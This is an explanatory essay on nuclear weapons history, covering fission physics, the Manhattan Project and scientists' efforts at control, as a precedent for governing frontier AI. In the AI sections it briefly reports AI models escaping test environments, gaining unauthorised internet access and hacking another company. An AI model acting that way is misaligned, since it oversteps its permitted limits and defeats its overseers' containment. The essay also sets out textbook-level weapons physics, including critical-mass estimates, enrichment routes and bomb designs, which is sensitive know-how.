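# Nuclear Weapons, Arms Control and Nonproliferation as Precedents for Governing AI

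## What are nuclear weapons made of, and why are they compared with AI?

A nuclear weapon is a bomb that gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms instead of the chemical reactions that power ordinary bombs. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Governments have since built up large arsenals and negotiated treaties, inspections and export controls to limit them. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now study this history because it includes the best-known attempt to restrain a technology that rival states want and that also has peaceful uses.

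Much of nuclear policy turns on the materials that a bomb needs, so the physics comes first.

### Fission and critical mass

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ in weight. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 (U-238) and 0.7% is the lighter uranium-235 (U-235). When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in an atom's core, strikes a U-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases about twenty million times as much energy as the explosion of one molecule of TNT, along with two or three neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, and if two do, the number of fissions doubles with every generation.

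In a small lump of U-235, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. The number of neutrons that escape depends on the lump's surface area, while the number produced depends on its volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the amount at which production just balances loss, and above it the chain reaction grows.

In early 1940, many physicists thought a uranium bomb was impossible because the U-238 in natural uranium absorbs too many neutrons. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large sample of pure U-235. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass a few months earlier but had not put numbers into it.

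*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) assumes that almost every collision between a neutron and a U-235 nucleus causes fission. A neutron would then travel 2.6 cm on average before a collision. The critical radius would be 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm, which gives a metal sphere weighing about 600 grams. A fast neutron covers 2.6 cm in 2.6 billionths of a second. At that rate, the number of neutrons would double about eighty times in a fifth of a millionth of a second, enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram.

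The speed matters because the heat blows the metal apart, and once it has expanded the neutrons escape and the reaction stops. Frisch and Peierls estimated the energy released before that point as

E = 0.2 M (r²/τ²) (√(r/r₀) − 1)

where M is the mass of uranium, r the radius of the sphere, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of about 2.7. For a sphere of 4.7 kg, with twice the critical radius, the formula gives a tenth of all the fission energy in the metal, or the equivalent of several thousand tons of dynamite. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would have a τ more than ten thousand times longer, and would do little more than burst its own casing.

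Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the critical mass of U-235, which is about 52 kg for a bare sphere. They had overestimated roughly eightfold how readily fast neutrons split U-235, and because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the resulting error in the radius became a much larger error in the mass. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), which reworked the problem, nonetheless judged their analysis fundamentally sound.

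A working bomb can contain less than the critical mass of a bare sphere. A shell of dense metal around the core reflects some of the escaping neutrons, and compression helps even more because doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

### Two routes to the material

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, diagrams two main routes to a bomb, one using uranium and the other plutonium. A state or terrorist group might also buy or steal either material. Fissile material here means uranium rich in U-235, or plutonium, that can sustain a bomb's explosive chain reaction.

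On the uranium route, a state mines uranium and then enriches it to raise its share of U-235. Most power reactors need a few per cent and weapons about 90%. Enrichment is difficult because U-235 and U-238 are chemically almost identical, so plants have to separate them by their small difference in weight. In gaseous diffusion, operators pump a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. One pass raises the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by 0.43% at best, so going from natural uranium to 90% takes more than 1,600 passes in series even in an ideal plant. Modern plants use fast-spinning centrifuges, which separate far more per stage. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units.

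The plutonium route starts in a reactor. A reactor can run on natural uranium if a material such as graphite slows the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split U-235 much more readily. U-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons and decay within days into plutonium-239, which is also fissile. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so they can be separated chemically, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers must operate by remote control behind thick shielding. A bare sphere of plutonium-239 is critical at about 10 kg, a fifth of the mass required for U-235.

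The simplest nuclear weapon is not hard to design once the material is available. In a gun-type bomb, a charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another so that they exceed the critical mass. Plutonium does not work in this design because reactor-produced plutonium contains a second isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously. These would start the reaction while the pieces were still coming together, and the bomb would fizzle. Plutonium needs implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a sphere evenly from all sides within microseconds. This is a serious engineering problem.

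This barrier can be overcome, though. In the 1960s the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired three young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb. According to Live Science's *Why It's So Hard to Make Nuclear Weapons*, they had a credible design by 1967, but weapons-grade uranium was difficult to get. The experiment ended with a design on paper, so it doesn't show how much skill machining and assembly require.

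### The Manhattan Project

Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum for the British government and added a shorter version without the mathematics. In the shorter version they called the weapon "practically irresistible" and doubted whether Britain could use it, since the radioactive fallout would kill large numbers of civilians. They feared that Germany might already be working on one. They argued that no shelter would be effective on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one, and Britain should start work at once. They also thought a separation plant could be small enough to avoid attracting attention. They estimated that 100,000 tubes, each a metre and a half long, would produce 100 grams of U-235 a day, enough for a bomb every week or two at a critical mass of 600 grams.

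A British committee studied the idea and reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The US government, which already had its own research under way, moved to a full-scale programme, and in 1942 the US Army took over construction under General Leslie Groves. The army named the effort after its first headquarters, in Manhattan, but most of the work was done at three other sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium. Hanford, in Washington State, ran the reactors and separated the plutonium. At the Los Alamos laboratory, in New Mexico, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bombs.

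*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the project's spending through the end of 1945, which came to $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Oak Ridge took 63% of it, Hanford 21% and Los Alamos 4%. Groves did not know which enrichment method would work, so he paid for several at once. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $512 million, and an electromagnetic plant cost $478 million. Nearly three-quarters of the total went to building plants and other one-off costs, and the rest to operations. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same breakdown by site and divides the cost through August 1945 by the four bombs built by then, which gives $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars. This average is somewhat misleading because the plants could keep producing, but it does convey what the first few weapons cost.

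The workforce was equally large. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found that it peaked at 125,310 employees in mid-1944, less than two years after the project had existed mainly on paper. Turnover was high, with about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving every month, so he estimates that around half a million people, roughly one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand workers at most.

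Oppenheimer made the same point to Congress in 1945. Without scientists there would have been no bomb, he said, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains the German failure similarly. German physicists understood much of the science, with some errors, but their programme never came near industrial production.

The supply of fissile material from Oak Ridge and Hanford also set the schedule of the bombings (Wellerstein, 2025, *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*). By July 1945 the United States had enough plutonium for a test and enough enriched uranium for one gun-type bomb. On 16 July the project exploded a plutonium device near Alamogordo, New Mexico, in the test that Oppenheimer had named Trinity. It did not test the uranium bomb because the designers trusted the gun design and had no uranium to spare.

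Germany had surrendered in May, and some of the project's scientists objected to using the bomb on a Japanese city without warning. On 6 August an American bomber dropped the uranium bomb, Little Boy, on Hiroshima. Little Boy held about 64 kg of enriched uranium, a hundred times the critical mass that Frisch and Peierls had calculated, and exploded with the force of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons of TNT). Three days later another aircraft dropped Fat Man on Nagasaki. Fat Man held 6.2 kg of plutonium and yielded about 21 kilotons. Estimates of the deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

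### Today's arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Most publish little about them, so the standard figures are estimates that researchers make from official statements, satellite images and calculations of how much fissile material each state has produced. The most recent estimates, for January 2026, are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

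| State | First test | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia (first test by the Soviet Union) | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 |
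| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none confirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes these and any warheads in storage that a state could still use. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The figures for deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are especially uncertain.

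The world total of nuclear warheads fell slightly during 2025, but only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will soon start rising too. China is expanding fastest, though even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. Outside estimates may also become less reliable, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lapsed in February 2026, ending the two governments' declarations under it.

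Most of these warheads are far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The most numerous American submarine warhead yields 90 kilotons, about six times as much as Little Boy. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light atoms, which releases much more energy. A thermonuclear weapon still needs fissile material for the fission explosion.

### How a frontier AI model is made

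Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer trains the network on an enormous body of text, computer code and images, using tens of thousands of specialised chips. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training runs last weeks or months, and the largest have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. Further training, partly on human ratings and partly on tasks that a computer can check, teaches the model to follow instructions and work through long problems. Engineers do not program the model's abilities line by line, and they often discover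 what it can do only by testing it. Private companies do nearly all of this work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The finished weights are a file, which some developers publish, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

Many people fear that criminals or governments could use AI models to break into computer systems or help make biological weapons. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece. Its main argument concerns loss of human control. People decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon, whereas an AI system much more capable than humans might pursue its own objectives. Digi24's *Bomba atomică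 nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that several leading companies have disclosed that advanced models escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised internet access. No large-scale damage has followed so far. Many also fear a race. If governments believe that a lead in AI will bring military dominance, each has a reason to hurry past safety checks, and a government that is falling behind might attack its rival's data centres while it still can.

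### Who draws the comparison

Elon Musk was warning by 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but the comparison became a policy proposal in 2023. That May, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body founded in 1957 that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an "IAEA for AI" the following month.

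Altman still refers to the agency often, according to Digi24, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has made the same comparison. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has likened the strongest models to nuclear material that could be used in weapons. Outside the industry, Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the United Nations to have technical staff who can examine the work of AI laboratories, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate, cite nuclear weapons among the global risks that governments have managed before. Critics have become more vocal. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting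 AI policy.

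## How much influence did the scientists who built the bomb have over it?

The physicists behind the bomb thought about its politics from the start. Frisch and Peierls discussed civilian deaths and the possibility of a German bomb in the same memorandum in which they calculated the critical mass, and from 1944 other scientists pressed governments to control the weapon or not to use it. They had almost no effect on the bombing of Japan, and they failed to stop the hydrogen bomb. But they helped win civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, and they may have contributed to two arms agreements with Moscow in the 1960s.

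### Bohr and Rotblat

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who developed the first quantum model of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the Allied project. He expected other countries to build bombs too, and he knew that thermonuclear reactions might make much larger ones possible. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he thought that effective control of atomic energy would require a very open world. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the project before the bomb was ready, while this might still earn some trust.

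Bohr's reputation got him meetings with both Churchill and Roosevelt. According to johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*, Churchill kept him waiting for five weeks, then gave him half of the promised hour on 16 May 1944. Bohr's son Aage, who was there, said that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys" and had no interest in approaching the Soviets. Bohr then wrote out his ideas, and Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took them to Roosevelt, who talked with Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed to like the proposal.

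Bohr had reached both Roosevelt and Churchill, but three weeks later they met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected his proposal. Their note of the conversation, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt professed not to know what Frankfurter had been talking about. Bush and Groves agreed the next day that Bohr was unlikely to be indiscreet.

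Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not persuade anyone else. CERN Courier calls him a notable exception among the project's scientists. The physicist Richard Feynman admitted to the BBC many years later that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

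### The case for a demonstration

The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had solved most of its technical problems by 1945, so its scientists had time to discuss what would happen after the war. In May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on wartime controls and postwar policy. Its members included Bush and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, served as its Scientific Panel. By 1 June the committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The target it had in mind was a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

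Compton told the Chicago scientists about this, and seven of them, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a reply within days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American monopoly could not last. It said that Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts, and that a country covering a fifth of the world's land would surely have uranium. Other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. It added that a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a weaker rival would be tempted to strike first.

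In June 1945, the Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, argued that only an international agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. The chances of reaching one would depend partly on how the United States first revealed the bomb. The report warned that other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and then suddenly used it. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

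They then considered what to do if control proved impossible. In that case, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start an arms race. They thought the United States would do better to keep the bomb secret for some years while it built up a stockpile. This part of their argument appealed only to national advantage.

The Franck Report said little about how a demonstration would end the war, which Stimson most needed to know. In a cover note, Compton objected that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also argued that if the bomb were not used in that war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next one would be like.

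Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017)). He left it with an assistant. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of it, later recalled feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. It's uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report, but Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) includes a memorandum of 26 June in which another aide summarised its basic arguments for him. The scientists' arguments therefore did get through in summary, but the committee had already made up its mind.

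On 16 June 1945, the Scientific Panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists disagreed about the bomb's use, and it sided with those who favoured military use. The panel wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It also disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, even though it was making a recommendation on one.

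The panel wanted the United States to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee accepted part of this and advised President Harry Truman to inform Stalin at the Potsdam conference. Truman told Stalin there that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say it was atomic. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

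### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, who had also worked on the Franck Report, tried to go straight to the president. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged Roosevelt to begin work on a bomb. In the spring of 1945 he brought a memorandum to Byrnes, who refused to pass it on. Szilard then started a petition among the project's scientists.

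Szilard sent an early version of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos on 4 July. In the cover letter he reminded them that people were condemning Germans for not protesting against the Nazis' immoral acts. On the same day, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser seeking evidence to use against Szilard.

Szilard softened his petition several times to win more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, no longer opposed the use of the bomb outright. Szilard and his co-signers asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. They argued that the American lead in atomic power brought an "obligation of restraint". Seventy people at Chicago signed, including Szilard, and another 67 signed at Oak Ridge.

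The army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge because, it said, the petition revealed that a usable bomb existed. Szilard had hoped that the physicist Edward Teller would collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked Teller out of it by saying that scientists had no business exerting that kind of political pressure, as Teller recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). A month earlier Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to use the bomb. Army rules also let workers know only what their own jobs required, so most of them had never heard of the bomb and could not have signed a petition about it.

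Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Truman never saw it. Postwar Army lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Few of them worked on weapons again, because they either did not want to or could not get a security clearance.

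Szilard's petition might not have changed Truman's mind even if he had read it. Burr describes historians' disagreement over whether Truman made a decision at all. Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his choice as a decision not to override existing plans. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he did choose between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. If Bernstein and Norris are right, Szilard was asking the president to reopen a question that his officials considered closed.

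The scientists were not united. In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the laboratory, poll the Chicago staff, and 150 people voted. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that 15% chose whatever use would be most effective militarily. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan and 26% a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, both followed by a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the weapon. Only 13% wanted to keep it out of the war altogether. The most popular option was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty bay or a naval base.

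### The fight for civilian control

The scientists entered public debate once the bomb was no longer secret. In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which proposed a part-time commission on which military officers could sit and heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House committee planned only one day of hearings. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill because they wanted a law quickly, but many of the younger scientists thought it would leave the army in charge of their field.

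In November, groups that had formed at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites joined together as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. The people behind the Franck Report founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited until his death in 1973. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress for longer hearings, and the public generally supported them. Politically active scientists were new to most Americans.

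The Senate responded by creating a special committee under Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, which hired the physicist Edward Condon as its scientific adviser. Condon had quit Los Alamos in 1943 after a few weeks because he objected to Groves's secrecy rules. The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) lists him as present when Groves testified on 28 November. Truman withdrew his support for May-Johnson, McMahon introduced his own bill in December, and Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946.

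The scientists won their main demand, civilian control of atomic energy. The McMahon Act gave the factories, laboratories and fissile material to an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also created a General Advisory Committee of scientists, which gave physicists a permanent way to advise the government.

Congress changed the bill considerably before passing it. In February 1946, while senators were still working on it, news broke that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada. Senators tightened the secrecy provisions, required a military officer to head the commission's weapons division, and added a Military Liaison Committee that could take its objections to higher officials. Most of the commission's early work was on weapons, so the scientists had much more effect on who ran the programme than on its purpose.

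This campaign succeeded where the petition had failed partly because Congress had to pass some law and could hear from the public first. In July 1945, the only person the scientists needed to persuade was the president, and the army controlled their mail.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing

After the first Soviet test in August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. All eight members who attended advised against a crash programme.

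The members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee gave technical and moral reasons for not developing the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Nobody had a design that worked. The bomb would need tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and reactors could produce it only by making less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs, which were already powerful enough to deter the Soviet Union. The Super's explosive force also had no natural limit, so using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale. Six members thought the United States should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and they argued that a test by anyone who broke the pledge could be detected.

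The commissioners voted three to two against the programme. Truman turned to a committee of three senior officials, and on 31 January 1950 he met them for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when the officials said yes, he ordered the work to go ahead.

The committee was right about the technical problem. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes continuing difficulties in the autumn of 1950 and new hopes only in the spring of 1951, after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a different design. The United States tested it in November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons, about 700 times that of Little Boy. It is more doubtful that a pledge could have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would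 have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness.

Oppenheimer's advice was later used against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, had charges drawn up. Nichols, the former colonel who had handled Szilard's petition, signed them as the commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The commission had known nearly all of this when it cleared him in 1947. The new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and continued to oppose it after Truman's decision.

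A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The hearing was officially an inquiry, so trial rules did not apply. The board members spent the week beforehand reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no security clearance and could not see the classified evidence, which included records of Oppenheimer's wartime interviews that Robb used to trap him. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers and sent Strauss reports on them.

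Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". The board found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired. The only scientist on each body cast the dissenting vote. The commission's majority dropped the hydrogen bomb charge and relied on defects of character and on his associations.

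In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, because the commission had broken its own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

Many physicists refused to speak to Teller after the hearing. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography of Oppenheimer, *American Prometheus* (2005), argues that the hearing taught scientists that they could serve the government only as experts on narrow technical questions. This seems a little too strong. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as advisers, and they strongly influenced his policy on nuclear testing. But they advised in private, and the president could dismiss them. Richard Nixon abolished their committee in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed his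 projects.

### Pugwash

Scientists could also talk to their Soviet colleagues directly. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine others, including Rotblat, signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later, 22 scientists and scholars from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where a rich industrialist had offered to host them. The meetings became regular and took the village's name. Participants did not speak for their governments, so they could try out ideas that diplomats could not.

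One such idea was a way to check a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators could not agree on how often foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes, on each other's territory to reduce the need for visits. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the proposal in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The two governments still disagreed about the number of inspections, and in 1963 they settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

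At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles could be dangerous, because if one side built them the other would respond by building more missiles. Soviet participants found this strange, since defence seemed obviously good to them, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling President Johnson in 1967 that it was good. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

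The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits the scientists with this change in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Soviet decisions depended on a few people at the top, so a well-connected physicist could have a large effect once he was convinced. But the scientists may have mattered less than this suggests, because the Soviet government chose its own delegates and had other reasons to sign. Its defences around Moscow worked poorly, and the United States had started to build its own. Both accounts fit the sequence of events. The black box proposal is a clearer case of influence because it can be traced from the conference to Khrushchev's letter, but it did not shape the treaty. Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

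### The AI researchers of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

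In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and the number later passed 1,200. The signers included Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. One week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

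Like the Chicago scientists, the signers disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than a panicked response in a crisis.

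Some researchers have gone further and resigned. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

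Unlike the scientists who built the bomb, the people building AI work for private companies. They can publish a letter and have it reported the same day, whereas Szilard's petition sat in army offices for the last weeks of the war. They can also explain why they quit, which Rotblat could not do when he left the Manhattan Project.

Their freedom has limits, though. In an earlier letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to The Hill, and six of them stayed anonymous. In 2024 journalists found that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the reports. Almost a quarter of the first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names,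 even though their employers' leaders were signing too.

Company shares also give AI researchers a financial reason to want fast progress, which the wartime physicists did not have. This makes it only somewhat more impressive that so many signed, because the tools they asked for would cost them nothing until someone used them. Being able to change jobs gives researchers some bargaining power with an employer, but moving to a competitor does little to slow the field.

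A second difference, which may matter more, is that Szilard and his co-signers opposed the people in charge of their project, while in 2026 many of the people in charge signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the letter is weak evidence of how much influence employees have over their companies. A disagreement between staff and management, perhaps over military work, would be a better test. Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter in 2026 against pressure from the Department of War, complaining that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

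The US government has not built the tools the signers asked for. By mid-September, President Donald Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press describes the accord as self-policing, and it does not limit the pace of development. On 25 September, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November.

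## Could the atomic secret be kept, and how long did the American monopoly last?

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, from the Trinity test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most officials in Washington had expected it to last much longer. The effort to keep the secret began before the monopoly, when a few physicists tried to keep fission research out of the journals before any government asked them to.

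### The physicists censor themselves

Szilard worried about secrecy almost as soon as he thought of the chain reaction. In 1935 he suggested to British physicists that they share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. In January 1939 he learned that German chemists had split uranium. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released, so it was unclear whether a chain reaction was possible.

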